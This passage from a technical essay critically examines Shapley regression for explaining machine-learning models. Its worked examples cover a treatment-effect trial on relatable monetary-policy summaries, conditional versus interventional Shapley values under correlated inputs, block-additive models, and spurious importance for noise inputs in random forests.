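| X-learner, support vector machine | 1.40 | 0.97 | 1.52 (0.93 to 2.11) | 2.79 (2.07 to 3.72) |
| X-learner, neural network | 1.32 | 0.84 | 0.39 (−0.12 to 0.89) | 2.00 (−0.77 to 4.92) |

The seven models roughly agree on the average effect, which ranges from 1.19 to 1.40 points. An ordinary linear regression gives 1.33.

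Joseph's confidence intervals for these averages look too narrow. The interval for the linear regression runs from 1.24 to 1.42, or 0.09 either side of the estimate. Bholat and colleagues report a standard error of 0.076 for the five content questions alone, which implies an interval of 0.15 either side, and the two extra questions should widen it. Joseph's intervals may be too narrow because his bootstrap draws new samples separately in each fold, so averaging over the folds cancels some of the variation that the interval should measure. With more realistic intervals, there is little evidence of a real difference between the models' averages.

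The models differ much more on who benefits most. The neural network and the causal forest estimated a similar effect for nearly everyone, while the X-learner based on a neural network estimated widely varying effects. The full-sample coefficients barely reflect this difference, since all seven lie between 0.84 and 1.02.

### Why the full sample is an easy test

If a model predicted a gain of exactly 1.27 points for every treated person, its treatment component in the full sample would be 1.27 for the treated and zero for everyone else. Average scores in the two groups also differ by 1.27, so the coefficient would be exactly one, even though the model had learned nothing about differences between people.

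Real models are close to this case. Let $p$ be the treated fraction of the sample and $D$ the difference in average scores between the groups. Let $\mu$ and $s$ be the mean and standard deviation of the estimated effects among the treated. Splitting the covariance into a part between the groups and a part within the treated group gives

$$\beta_{\text{full}}=w\,\frac{D}{\mu}+(1-w)\,\beta_{\text{treated}},\qquad w=\frac{(1-p)\mu^2}{(1-p)\mu^2+s^2}.$$

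For the causal forest, $\mu$ is 1.19 and $p$ is 0.54. If the estimated effects had a standard deviation of 0.2 points, $w$ would be 0.94, and the formula would give a full-sample coefficient of 1.02, close to the reported 1.01. Raising the treated-only coefficient from zero to one would change the full-sample coefficient by only 0.06. The full-sample regression therefore mostly tests whether the model gets the average effect right and can hardly detect whether it assigns larger effects to the right people.

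Joseph makes much the same point, but wrongly adds that a coefficient of one among the treated implies a coefficient of one in the full sample. If the support vector machine overstated every effect by one point, the intercept of the treated-only regression would absorb the error and the coefficient would stay at 0.99, but the full-sample coefficient would fall to about 0.6. An analyst needs both regressions, because the full-sample regression mainly checks the level of the effects and the treated-only regression mainly checks their spread.

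### What the treated-only coefficients show

Joseph considers three models to have learned a reliable distribution of effects: the support vector machine, the X-learner based on a random forest, and the X-learner based on a support vector machine. Their treated-only coefficients are all significant at the 5% level.

This is generous to the support vector machine, because although its coefficient of 0.99 looks almost perfect, the interval from −0.16 to 2.09 is also compatible with estimated effects that are pure noise or only half as spread out as they should be. The p-value is 0.04 even though the interval includes zero, because the test is one-sided and the interval is two-sided.

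The causal forest's coefficient of 0.24 doesn't show that its estimates are wrong, either, because its interval, −1.38 to 1.76, includes one. The interval is wide because the forest estimated similar effects for different people, and the coefficient on a component that varies little has a large standard error. The two models' intervals overlap so much that the trial can't establish which model estimates individual effects better.

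### Zero on the age curve

Joseph examined age more closely than any other characteristic. He plotted the age term against age for everyone in the treatment group. The term rose with age in all the models, and in the two based on support vector machines it levelled off between the ages of 60 and 70. It was negative for many younger people.

Zero on this curve stands for the effect on a person of average age in the control group, about 41. A negative value means a smaller gain than that, not that the relatable summary made someone understand less. Suppose a model has learned that the treatment effect is $0.87+0.01\times\text{age}$. The table shows how the same estimates look with three different background groups.

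| Average age of background group | Common term $\phi_t$ | Age term at 21 | Age term at 41 | Age term at 61 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 21 | 1.08 | 0 | +0.20 | +0.40 |
| 41 | 1.28 | −0.20 | 0 | +0.20 |
| 61 | 1.48 | −0.40 | −0.20 | 0 |

The total effect is 1.08 points for the 21-year-old, 1.28 for the 41-year-old and 1.48 for the 61-year-old, whichever background the analyst chooses. The background changes only how each total is divided between the common term and the age term. An older background group moves the whole curve down and the point where it crosses zero to the right, but doesn't change the curve's shape or its treated-only coefficient.

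For most models, the confidence intervals of individuals' age terms included zero at all ages. Joseph explains that this means the data could not clearly distinguish the effect on these people from the effect at the average age. It does not show that the summary failed to help them. If the background data consisted of 20-year-olds, many of the same intervals might exclude zero.

The curves from the support vector machines cross zero at about 41, which Joseph finds reassuring, but the crossing follows largely from how the age terms are calculated. If the background is a single average person, the age term at that person's age is zero in every model, good or bad. If the background is the whole control group, positive and negative age terms roughly balance, so any steadily rising curve must cross zero in the middle. A curve that flattens at older ages should cross a little before the average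 age.

He also reports that the age terms were significantly higher for the oldest fifth than for the youngest fifth in all seven models. Because this comparison doesn't use the comprehension scores, it confirms that the models learned a slope but doesn't test whether the slope is right.

### Significant, but on the wrong scale

The regressions in the last column of the results table do use the scores. The age terms of the two support vector models have coefficients of 5.01 and 2.79, with p-values that round to zero. Taken literally, the first coefficient means the differences between ages that the model learned should be five times as large. The random forest's coefficient, 0.92, is much closer to one but is not significant.

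Joseph concludes that the general shape of the two support vector curves may be trustworthy, but that the values for individuals need caution. The caution about individual values is clearly right, but the claim about the shape is doubtful. The regression contains only the age term and an intercept, so it can't separate the treatment's effect at different ages from the ordinary effect of age on the scores.

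That ordinary effect of age was large. Across all four summaries, Bholat and colleagues found that people aged 55 and over answered on average 0.99 more of the five content questions correctly than those aged 18 to 24, after adjusting for other characteristics. They were also 34 and 30 percentage points more likely to answer the two applied questions correctly. These differences add up to about 1.6 points out of seven, more than the effect of the relatable summary.

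Suppose that without the treatment, scores rise by 0.4 points per decade of age, which is close to what these figures suggest, and that a model has learned that the treatment effect rises by 0.1 points per decade. Among the treated, scores rise each decade by 0.4 points plus the true change in the treatment effect. The regression divides this sum by the model's 0.1.

| True rise in the treatment effect per decade | Rise in treated people's scores per decade | Treated-only coefficient | Coefficient if only the treatment effect counted |
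|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.4 | 4 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 5 | 1 |
| 0.2 | 0.6 | 6 | 2 |

In the middle row, the model is perfect, yet the coefficient is five. In the first row, the treatment helps all ages equally, so the model's age term is spurious, yet the coefficient is four and could easily be significant. The reported 5.01 therefore can't show whether the model's age effect is too small, correct or spurious.

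The same problem affects the regressions on the whole treatment effect, which also includes the age term. It might explain why the support vector machine has a coefficient of 0.99 for the whole effect but 5.01 for the age term. If the age term made up a fifth of the variance of the estimated effects, and the rest were noise unrelated to both age and the scores, the overall coefficient would be about one. An overall coefficient near one therefore doesn't mean that the coefficient of each part is near one.

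### Comparing treated and untreated people of the same age

The remedy is to bring back the control group, which shows how scores vary with age in the absence of the treatment. Chernozhukov, Demirer and colleagues (2017), in *Generic Machine Learning Inference on Heterogenous Treatment Effects in Randomized Experiments*, do this with two separate coefficients:

$$y=\alpha'X_1+\beta_1(D-p)+\beta_2(D-p)(S-\bar S)+\varepsilon .$$

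Here $D$ is one for treated people and zero for the rest, and $p$ is the probability of treatment. $S$ is a model's estimate of the treatment effect, made from other data, and $\bar S$ is its average. $X_1$ contains an intercept and controls such as the predicted score without treatment. If $p$ differs between people, the regression also needs weights.

The first coefficient, $\beta_1$, is the average treatment effect. The second, $\beta_2$, is the slope of the true effects on the estimated ones. It is one if the model is perfect, and zero if the effects don't vary or the estimates are unrelated to them. Since $D-p$ averages zero at every age, the product $(D-p)(S-\bar S)$ is uncorrelated with anything that depends on age alone, so the tendency of older people to score higher can't inflate $\beta_2$. The last column of the table above shows the values $\beta_2$ would take.

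The method also needs weaker assumptions than Joseph's theory, which requires the model to converge to the truth. Chernozhukov and colleagues accept that the model's output may be a bad guess and measure only how well it lines up with the real effects. In a simulation with 1,000 observations and no treatment effect for anyone, a random forest still produced varying estimates, and the regression brought them close to the true value of zero.

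The R function *test_calibration* (R Documentation) implements a version for causal forests. One coefficient checks the forest's average prediction and the other checks the differences it predicts between people. Both should equal one. *Structured Payment in Pawnshop Borrowing* (2026) uses this test and easily rejects the hypothesis that the treatment had the same effect on all borrowers. Running it on Joseph's seven models would be a natural next step.

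Another option is to group people by their estimated treatment effects and compare treated with untreated people in each group. *Statistical Inference for Heterogeneous Treatment Effects Discovered by Generic Machine Learning* (2022) shows how to obtain valid confidence intervals for the effects in such groups, assuming only random assignment and random sampling, however poor the model is. It also warns that machine learning may miss real differences in small samples with many characteristics. In the Bank's trial, each fifth of the sample would contain about 230 people. Judging by the spread of scores in the original regressions, the effect in the top fifth would have to exceed that in the bottom fifth by at least half a point for the difference to be statistically significant. The trial was large enough to measure an average gain of 1.27 points, but not to detect small differences between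 groups.

### What the randomisation covers

The trial assigned the summaries at random, so the difference in average scores can be read as causal. The main threat to that reading is that people dropped out at different rates, about 22% of those who started with the technical summary and 14% of those who started with the relatable one. Among those who stayed, Bholat and colleagues found no significant differences between the two groups in age, gender, income, region or interest in economic news. If the people who gave up on the technical text would have scored badly, the control group's average is too high and the true effect is larger than 1.27.

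Random assignment also allows a causal comparison within an age group. If the relatable summary raised scores more among people over 60 than among people in their twenties, the summary would have caused both gains. But age was not randomised, and older and younger participants may also differ in education, which the experiment didn't record, or in experience with mortgages and savings. The age term therefore shows which age groups the summary helped more, but doesn't establish that age caused the difference.

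Without randomisation, even estimating the treatment's effect requires further assumptions. *Inference on Variable Importance for Treatment Effect Heterogeneity* lists the usual ones, chiefly that treated and untreated people with the same recorded characteristics are comparable, and that people of every kind had some chance of being in either group. Shapley values can't reveal a violation. In a simulation in *ConfoundingSHAP* (2026), one variable influences both who gets the treatment and the outcome, but not the size of the treatment effect. Leaving it out would bias the estimate, yet Shapley values can give it little or no credit for the estimated effect, because its influence on the outcome cancels when the outcome without treatment is subtracted from the outcome with it. The main effect of age cancels in Joseph's calculation for the same reason.

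Joseph suggests that the relatable summary worked better for older people because it drew on lived experience. He cites a review in which knowledge of monetary policy mostly rises with age, but the review doesn't measure how much people gain from a better text. The two summaries also differed in length and difficulty. Another group in the original trial read a shortened plain-English summary without the new everyday examples. In the original regressions, this group scored about 0.74 points higher on the seven questions than readers of the technical summary, more than half the relatable group's gain. A better test of Joseph's explanation would randomly assign older and younger readers to one of two texts of equal length and difficulty, only one of which refers to everyday life.

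## Correlated inputs: one model, several possible divisions of credit

In the Bank's trial, age may have stood in for education and experience, which nobody recorded. Correlation between recorded inputs causes a different problem. There can be several reasonable ways to divide the same prediction between two correlated inputs, and all of them may pass a Shapley regression's tests.

In a simple example, two inputs, $x_1$ and $x_2$, are standard normal with a correlation of 0.9. The outcome is $y=x_1+\eta$, where $\eta$ is independent noise, and the model has learned this relationship perfectly, so $f=x_1$. The second input appears in neither the equation for the outcome nor the model. Whether it gets any credit depends on how the analyst fills in missing inputs.

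### Two divisions of one prediction

If only $x_2$ is known, interventional filling averages the prediction over all values of $x_1$ in the population, which gives the baseline of zero. Learning $x_2$ never changes the prediction, so $x_1$ receives credit for the whole prediction and $x_2$ receives none.

Conditional Shapley values use the correlation. Among observations with a given value of $x_2$, the average of $x_1$ is $0.9x_2$, so the expected prediction moves to $0.9x_2$ when $x_2$ is revealed first. If $x_2$ is revealed second, it adds nothing, because $x_1$ already fixes the prediction. Averaging over the two orders gives

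$$\phi_2=\tfrac12(0.9x_2+0)=0.45x_2,\qquad \phi_1=\tfrac12\bigl[x_1+(x_1-0.9x_2)\bigr]=x_1-0.45x_2 .$$

The two components have standard deviations of 0.63 and 0.45, so the unused input accounts for about 42% of the mean absolute contributions. Joseph's share, which is calculated within each observation and then averaged, is about 44%.

If we regress the outcome on the conditional components, both coefficients are one, because the components add up to $x_1$ and so $y=\phi_1+\phi_2+\eta$. With a noise standard deviation of one and 1,000 held-out observations, the coefficient for $x_2$ has a standard error of about 0.10, which puts it about ten standard errors above zero. An input with no role in the model or the outcome is therefore highly statistically significant, and its contributions appear to have exactly the right scale.

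An ordinary regression of $y$ on $x_1$ and $x_2$ would give $x_2$ a slope of zero. In the Shapley regression, the fitted values change by $0.45(\beta^S_2-\beta^S_1)$ when $x_2$ rises by one unit, so here equal coefficients, rather than a zero coefficient on $x_2$, indicate that $x_2$ is irrelevant.

### Why any division can pass

This result doesn't depend on the normal distribution or on the Shapley formula. Suppose a model's prediction equals the mean of the outcome given the inputs, so that $y=f(x)+e$ and the error $e$ averages zero at every value of the inputs. Split the prediction into components in any way, as long as they add up:

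$$f(x)=\phi_0+\sum_k\phi_k(x)\quad\Longrightarrow\quad y=\phi_0+\sum_k 1\cdot\phi_k(x)+e .$$

The error is uncorrelated with every function of the inputs, including every component. So in a large sample, least squares gives each component a coefficient of one, as long as no component is an exact linear combination of the others.

Even an absurd division can produce two coefficients of one. Giving $10x_2$ to the second input and $x_1-10x_2$ to the first would do so, as would giving the second input a random number $r$ and the first input the rest, $x_1-r$. A Shapley regression tests calibration, meaning whether the contributions, as divided, have the right scale to add up to the outcome, but not whether the division is fair.

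The choice of division does affect the coefficients when the model is wrong. Suppose a second model learns $f=(x_1+x_2)/2$. This mistake is realistic, since penalised regression tends to spread weight over correlated inputs, and hard to notice, because the predictions still capture 95% of the variance of $x_1$. The table shows both models under both versions.

| Model | Filling of missing inputs | Component of $x_1$ | Component of $x_2$ | Coefficients |
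|---|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1$ | Interventional | $x_1$ | 0 | 1, undefined |
| $x_1$ | Conditional | $x_1-0.45x_2$ | $0.45x_2$ | 1, 1 |
| $(x_1+x_2)/2$ | Interventional | $0.5x_1$ | $0.5x_2$ | 2, 0 |
| $(x_1+x_2)/2$ | Conditional | $0.725x_1-0.225x_2$ | $0.725x_2-0.225x_1$ | 1.53, 0.47 |

The regression in the third row reveals the mistake. Its coefficients double the contribution of $x_1$ and remove that of $x_2$, which restores the true relation. The regression in the last row fits the outcome equally well, but a reader would conclude from it that the model correctly uses $x_2$ and only overstates it. This seems to me a strong reason to use interventional values in a Shapley regression. The shares don't reveal the mistake in either version, because they are always equal for the second model.

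### What Joseph's theorems assume

These results appear to contradict two of Joseph's theorems. Joseph (2020) states that a decomposition is unbiased if and only if every coefficient is 1. Joseph (2024) states that a single component is an unbiased estimate of the true component if its coefficient is 1, and that it is unbiased everywhere if its coefficient is 1 in every region of the data. The conditional components of $f=x_1$ meet all these conditions, because $y=\phi_1+\phi_2+\eta$ holds in every region.

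Part of the explanation is that the theorems compare a model's component with a "true" component calculated from the data-generating process using the same rule for missing inputs. If that rule is conditional, the true component of $x_2$ is also $0.45x_2$, so the model's is exactly right. This match can show that the model has learned the process, but it doesn't support the choice of rule.

The 2024 theorem also depends on independent inputs, because it relies on Joseph's result that the components converge, which he proves for that case. If $x_1$ and $x_2$ were independent, knowing $x_2$ would not change the expected value of $x_1$, so the conditional and interventional versions would coincide and $x_2$ would get no credit under either. The zero-or-one theorem needs the same assumption, since the conditional component of $x_2$ has a coefficient of one here even though $x_2$ is absent from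 the process.

The proof has a gap even with independent inputs. Joseph argues that the coefficients are one when the components have reached their true values, and then infers the converse, that the components have reached their true values when the coefficients are one. The lottery is a counterexample to the converse.

The theorem's conclusion is also weaker than it sounds because it concerns only averages. Over the whole sample, $0.45x_2$ averages zero, which happens to equal the interventional answer. Among observations with $x_2$ above one, it averages 0.69, while the interventional answer is still zero. The coefficient is also one in that region, so checking it region by region doesn't reveal the difference.

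The terminology can easily lead readers to compute the wrong version. Joseph's values are interventional, but a reader who took the phrase "conditional expectations" in the 2020 text literally would choose software for conditional values and give $x_2$ a share of 44% instead of zero. To avoid a similar confusion, *Causal Shapley Values* (2020) reserves "interventional" for interventions on the algorithm and uses "causal" for values that account for how the inputs affect one another in reality.

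### Correlation also makes coefficients less precise

Choosing interventional values doesn't remove a second effect of correlation, which concerns precision. Suppose that the outcome really depends on both inputs, $y=x_1+x_2+\eta$, and that an analyst fits a linear regression to $m$ observations. The variance of each slope is approximately

$$\operatorname{var}(b_k)\approx\frac{\sigma^2}{m}\cdot\frac{1}{1-\rho^2},$$

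where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the noise and $\rho$ is the correlation between the inputs. A correlation of 0.9 makes the last factor $1/0.19$, or about 5.3. The standard error is therefore 2.3 times as large, and the analyst needs 5.3 times as much data for the same precision.

The reason is that $x_1$ and $x_2$ seldom differ by much, so the data contain little information about their separate effects. Their joint effect is much easier to estimate, because when the estimate of one slope is too high, the other is usually too low. With 100 observations and a noise standard deviation of one, each slope has a standard error of 0.23, but their sum has a standard error of only 0.10.

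A Shapley regression can make this harmless variation look like a fault in the model. Suppose the training slopes are 1.3 and 0.7, and the held-out slopes are 0.8 and 1.2. Deviations of this size are ordinary with a standard error of 0.23. The Shapley regression coefficients are the ratios of held-out to training slopes, 0.62 and 1.71. Taken at face value, they mean the model overstates the first input and understates the second, although both true slopes are one and the slopes add up to two in both the training and held-out data.

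Low precision also weakens the test that worked well in the third row of the table. In that model, the true coefficient on the contribution of $x_2$ is zero. With 100 held-out observations, the standard error of its estimate is 0.46 when the inputs have a correlation of 0.9, compared with 0.20 when they are uncorrelated. At the higher correlation, a 95% confidence interval extends about 0.9 either side of the estimate, so it could easily include both zero and one.

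### Faithful to the model

Janzing and colleagues argue for interventional values. Their main example is a two-valued version of the one above, in which the model returns $x_1$ and $x_2$ always equals $x_1$. Conditional values give half of the credit to $x_2$, although changing $x_2$ cannot change the output.

Under conditional filling, $x_2$ can receive credit even though the model does not use it and the Shapley value gives nothing to a player who adds nothing. Janzing and colleagues explain this by distinguishing the model from the game. The property applies to the payoff $v(S)$, which changes when $x_2$ becomes known because $x_2$ carries information about $x_1$. The Shapley formula therefore correctly gives $x_2$ credit in this game.

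Their causal argument concerns only the numbers entered into the algorithm, which cause the output whatever the causal relations in the outside world. To find the effect of one number, an analyst should therefore set it to a chosen value and leave the distribution of the others unchanged, as interventional filling does.

Janzing and colleagues also ran experiments with linear models, where they took an input's slope times its distance from the mean as its correct contribution. In one, they repeatedly picked four of the 561 measurements in a smartphone data set at random and predicted one from the other three. Conditional Shapley values were further from the correct contributions than interventional ones. This is weaker evidence than it appears, because for a linear model the contribution they treat as correct is the interventional Shapley value by definition. The experiments show how far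 apart the two versions can be, but the case for interventional values depends on the argument about causes.

### Faithful to the data

The case for conditional values starts with the unrealistic observations that interventional filling can create. In half of the artificial cases built from an observation with $x_2=2$, $x_1$ is negative. In reality, $x_1$ is negative in only about one in 55,000 cases where $x_2=2$.

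Two models can therefore agree on almost every real case and still have different interventional values. Suppose one model is $f=x_1$, and another is identical except that it returns a wildly different value when the inputs differ by more than two. The inputs are that far apart in fewer than one in 100,000 real observations, but in about 16% of observations whose inputs are filled in independently. Conditional values would be almost the same for both models.

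In *Explaining Individual Predictions when Features are Dependent*, Aas, Jullum and Løland (2019) therefore developed better ways to estimate conditional values. One method weights each background observation by how close its known inputs are to those of the case under study. Another assumes a normal distribution and calculates the conditional means directly. In *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*, Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020) add that interventional values can hide a model's indirect dependence on a sensitive characteristic. If $x_2$ were a person's ethnicity and $x_1$ a close proxy for it, interventional values would give ethnicity no credit, even though predictions differed greatly between ethnic groups.

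I find the point about artificial observations the stronger of the two. An auditor who wants to know whether predictions differ between groups can compare the predictions directly, without dividing credit. But there is no similar workaround when a model's interventional values come from regions where nobody has checked its behaviour.

Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) argue in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* that the right kind of Shapley value depends on its use. They prefer interventional values for a loan applicant who wants to know which changes would alter the bank's decision. For a biologist looking for genes related to a disease, they prefer conditional values, which spread credit over correlated genes even if the model used only one of them. A Shapley regression is a harder case because researchers use it to learn about the data, but its components may describe only the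 model.

The choice can make a large difference. In *Statistical Aspects of SHAP*, Herren, Hahn and Alcantara (2026) compared several background distributions for explaining the prediction of $-2x_1+1.5x_2+0.5x_3$ at the point where all three inputs equal one.

| Background | $x_1$ | $x_2$ | $x_3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent, centred on zero | −2.00 | 1.50 | 0.50 |
| Correlated, centred on zero | −0.39 | −0.03 | 0.41 |
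| Independent, centred on the point itself | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the second row, $x_1$ and $x_2$ have a correlation of 0.9. The contribution of $x_2$ is close to zero, although its slope is 1.5, because a high $x_2$ makes a high $x_1$ more likely, which lowers the prediction. Herren and colleagues conclude that the question of which version is right has no general answer, because the background distribution is part of the definition of the quantity being estimated.

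Causal knowledge can sometimes settle how to divide the credit. *Causal Shapley Values* fills in missing inputs according to what would happen if someone actually changed the known ones. In the example with $f=x_1$, if $x_1$ causes $x_2$, or a third variable causes both, changing $x_2$ does not affect $x_1$, so $x_2$ gets no credit. But if $x_2$ causes $x_1$, changing $x_2$ also changes $x_1$, and $x_2$ gets $0.45x_2$, which is reasonable for an indirect cause of the outcome. All three causal structures can produce the same data, so no regression on those data can show which one is correct.

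### Objections to Shapley values in general

Some critics see problems beyond the choice of version. Sundararajan and Najmi argued that the many versions make the uniqueness theorem meaningless, and they also described a problem that occurs even when the inputs are uncorrelated. In the model $x_1+x_2$, each input is either 1 or 2, and $x_1$ equals 2 in 90% of cases but $x_2$ in only 10%. When both equal 2, $x_1$ receives a credit of 0.1 and $x_2$ a credit of 0.9, although the model treats them identically.

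Janzing and colleagues reply that this is the right result, because the contributions explain why the prediction differs from its average, and the input with the unusual value is responsible for most of that difference. I agree on this example. But their reply doesn't resolve the broader complaint about the number of versions. Joseph's condition of equal baselines doesn't resolve it either, since both divisions of $f=x_1$ already have a baseline of zero.

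Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, argue that each version has mathematical problems and that repairing them requires further assumptions, such as a causal model. For example, if the data contain an exact copy of $x_1$ that the model never uses, conditional values give $x_1$ and the copy half of the credit each. With two copies, each of the three gets a third. Extra columns in the data can thus take away most of an input's importance. Interventional values avoid this but rely on artificial observations. Chen, Janizek and colleagues accept that users have to choose a version, but don't consider this an objection to Shapley values as such.

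Shapley values may also be a poor guide to how the model behaves near a given input. They add up to the prediction and combine linearly across models. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2024) prove that, for sufficiently flexible models, methods with these two properties can do no better than random guessing at questions like whether a small increase in an input would raise the prediction.

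Even in a model with one input, the input's Shapley contribution does not show whether a small increase in it would raise or lower the prediction. With background data that are symmetric around zero, the models $f=x$ and $g=2x-x^3$ both have a baseline of zero and predict 1 at $x=1$, so the input's contribution is 1 in both. But a small increase in $x$ from that point raises the first prediction and lowers the second. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding what one wants to know and then querying the model directly. For a Shapley regression, this is another reason to plot the learned curves.

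In *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability*, Huang and Marques-Silva (2023) compare Shapley values with a logical notion of relevance. An input is relevant if it belongs to some minimal set of inputs whose values guarantee the prediction. They construct classifiers in which irrelevant inputs get more credit than relevant ones.

The following small model has the same property. Two inputs are each 0 or 1 with equal probability, independently of each other. The model returns 1 whenever $x_1=1$. If $x_1=0$, it returns 4 when $x_2=0$ and 0 when $x_2=1$. For the case $x_1=x_2=1$, the first input alone guarantees the prediction of 1, and the second is irrelevant. The baseline is 1.5, and the expected prediction is 1 when only $x_1$ is known and 0.5 when only $x_2$ is known. The Shapley values are

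$$\phi_1=\tfrac12(1-1.5)+\tfrac12(1-0.5)=0,\qquad \phi_2=\tfrac12(0.5-1.5)+\tfrac12(1-1)=-0.5 .$$

The Shapley values here give all the credit to the irrelevant input and none to the one that guarantees the prediction, so reading them as showing which input determined the prediction would be completely wrong. The calculation is still correct, because learning that $x_2=1$ rules out the very high score of 4 and so lowers the expected prediction. Which input guarantees a prediction is a different question from how much each input changes the expected prediction, so "refutation", the word Huang and Marques-Silva use in the title of a later paper, is too strong.

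Their own later work supports this more moderate reading. In *Towards Trustable SHAP Scores* (2025), Letoffe, Huang and Marques-Silva keep the Shapley formula but change the payoff. For example, a coalition's payoff could be one if its inputs guarantee the prediction and zero otherwise. In the small model, $x_1$ would then get 1 and $x_2$ 0. But such contributions add up to one instead of to the prediction, so they could not serve as the regressors in Joseph's method.

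Buckmann and Potjagailo (2025) cite several of these critics but attribute the problem to the approximations used to calculate Shapley values. This misses the point of the criticism, because the $0.45x_2$ in the first example and the zero in the last one are exact, and more computing power would not change them. Another warning in their paper is more relevant to everyday use. *Interpreting Interpretability* (Kaur, Nori and colleagues, 2020) found that practitioners often misunderstand Shapley values and make better use of models simple enough to read directly.

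### Separate interaction terms

Joseph (2020) offers the Shapley–Taylor decomposition as a practical way to handle dependent inputs. Under interventional filling, it doesn't change the division of credit for $f=x_1$, because that model has no interactions.

Under conditional filling, the main effects are $x_1$ and $0.9x_2$, and the interaction is

$$v(\{1,2\})-v(\{1\})-v(\{2\})+v(\emptyset)=x_1-x_1-0.9x_2+0=-0.9x_2 .$$

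The model contains no interaction, but the decomposition produces a large one that exactly cancels the main effect of $x_2$. In this version, Joseph's advice to look at the size of the interaction terms makes some sense, because the term does reveal the correlation. But the remedy breaks the regression, because the last two components are the same column with opposite signs and least squares can't assign them separate coefficients. The same happens for every linear model of two correlated normal inputs, since the interaction is a combination of the two main effects.

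### Grouping related inputs

Treating $x_1$ and $x_2$ as a single player works better, because the group's contribution is then $x_1$ in both versions, with no other input to share the credit. More generally, if the groups are independent of each other, interventional and conditional values agree for every group.

Grouping also solves the problem of precision. In the example where both inputs affect the outcome, with 100 observations, two separate contributions of the right size would have coefficients with standard errors of 0.23, while the coefficient of their combined contribution has a standard error of only 0.05. However, the combined coefficient doesn't show which member of the group matters, and a group can appear useful even if one of its inputs is useless.

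Correlated inputs should be grouped together. Joseph's group of "others" in the Brazilian study included the school's passing rate and the parents' education. Both probably correlate with a student's earlier score, which was one of the inputs he kept separate, so the division of credit between that score and the group remained ambiguous.

### Structure built into the model

An analyst can also choose the groups before fitting the model. Buckmann and Potjagailo describe block-additive models, which have the form

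$$F(x)=\sum_j f^{\,j}(x^{\,j}),$$

where each $x^{\,j}$ is a block of related inputs, such as labour-market data or energy prices. Inputs can interact within a block but not across blocks. Each block's contribution can be read directly from its own function, without artificial combinations of inputs from different blocks.

This restriction need not reduce accuracy much. Bianchi, Büchner and Tamoni forecast returns on US government bonds using a neural network with separate parts for different groups of economic variables, and it did at least as well as a network without the restriction. Buckmann and Potjagailo take this as a sign that structure can also help, because it prevents a model from learning accidental patterns in short economic series.

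Additivity doesn't settle which version of Shapley values to use, however. The model $f=x_1$ is additive, yet conditional Shapley values still give credit to a correlated $x_2$. The advantage of additivity comes from reading the contributions off the model, which amounts to choosing the interventional version. If the blocks are correlated, their separate functions also remain hard to estimate, for the same reason as the two slopes above.

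*Blockwise boosted inflation* (Buckmann, Potjagailo and Schnattinger, 2025) models UK inflation with a trend and separate blocks for domestic and global demand and supply. Some indicators, such as the unemployment gap (how far unemployment is from its normal level), enter both a demand block and a supply block. To separate the two roles, the model constrains the indicator's effect to opposite directions, so that higher unemployment can only lower predicted inflation in the demand block and only raise it in the supply block. The model forecasts about as well as a random forest. It attributes the recent surge in inflation to supply, demand and a rising trend, whereas a version without these constraints produces no plausible cycle in demand.

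The constraints make the results easier to reconcile with economic theory, but the data still don't determine the division. If $g(u)$ is any function that rises with the unemployment gap $u$, subtracting it from the demand block and adding it to the supply block leaves every prediction unchanged. Both blocks still obey their constraints, but credit has moved from one to the other. The reported division therefore depends on details of the fitting procedure, such as how strongly it penalises large effects.

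A Shapley regression on the two blocks couldn't detect the change either, because a well-calibrated model would have coefficients of one both before and after. Buckmann and Potjagailo acknowledge that such models remain predictive tools and don't fully identify economic causes. Letting each indicator enter only one block would remove this particular ambiguity, but the modeller would have to decide in advance whether unemployment reflects demand or supply.

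## Irrelevant inputs: false signals and variable selection

An irrelevant input can receive credit through correlation, or because a flexible model memorises it, even if it is pure noise, unrelated to the outcome and to all the other inputs.

In an extreme case, a model uses only a random ID number and predicts the outcome of the training observation with the nearest ID. Each training observation is its own nearest neighbour, so the model reproduces every training outcome exactly. With the training sample as background data, the ID's Shapley component for each training observation equals that observation's outcome minus the training mean. Regressing the training outcomes on this component gives a coefficient of exactly one and no residuals, which looks like perfect alignment.

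For a new observation, the model returns the outcome of an unrelated training case, so the true coefficient is zero. With 1,000 new observations, the estimated coefficient has a standard error of about 0.03. This estimate is far more precise than the erratic coefficients of small components, because a memorised component varies as much as the outcome.

The ID's Shapley share is 100% in both samples, so computing the share on held-out data doesn't reveal the problem. Any input that affects the predictions has a positive share, because a share averages absolute values. Even if every input is noise, the shares add up to 100%. A share of 5% can therefore come from a weak real effect or from noise, and there is no fixed value below which an input counts as irrelevant.

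### Loecher's experiments with random forests

Real models are less extreme. Each tree in a random forest trains on a random draw that contains about 63% of the observations, called its in-bag observations. The rest are out-of-bag for that tree. So when the forest predicts a training case, most of its trees were trained on that case's outcome.

In *From unbiased MDI Feature Importance to Explainable AI for Trees*, Loecher (2020) trained a forest to predict survival on the Titanic from age, sex, ticket class and the passenger's ID number. The ID had a sizeable average absolute Shapley value. Shuffling the IDs made little difference, which is strong evidence that the forest was fitting noise.

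He then simulated 120 observations with five inputs, one continuous and four categorical, with 2, 4, 10 and 20 categories. When all five were noise, the Shapley values strongly favoured the continuous input and those with many categories. An input with two categories offers a tree only one possible split, while a continuous input with 120 different values offers 119. The tree uses whichever split fits the training data best, so an input with more splits has more chances to fit the noise.

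A larger simulation had 50 inputs, the first with two possible values, the second with three, and so on up to 51. Only five inputs, all among the first ten, affected the outcome, and their effects were weak. Moving one of them from its lowest to its highest value raised the odds of a positive outcome by about 49%. The table shows how well several importance scores separated these five inputs from the other 45. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen relevant input ranks above a randomly chosen noise input, so guessing would give 0.5.

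| Importance score | AUC |
|---|---|
| Gini importance (improvement from an input's splits on training data) | 0.10 |
| Shapley values, in-bag only | 0.56 |
| Permutation importance | 0.65 |
| Shapley values, all observations | 0.66 |
| Shapley values, out-of-bag only | 0.73 |
| Shapley values after Loecher's 2023 correction | 0.89 |
| Best corrected version of Gini importance | 0.92 |

The relevant inputs were all among those with the fewest values. The design is therefore especially hard for any score that favours inputs with many values, which is why Gini importance did much worse than guessing. *A Debiased MDI Feature Importance Measure for Random Forests* (2019), which introduced this type of simulation, found that the bias of Shapley values grows with tree depth.

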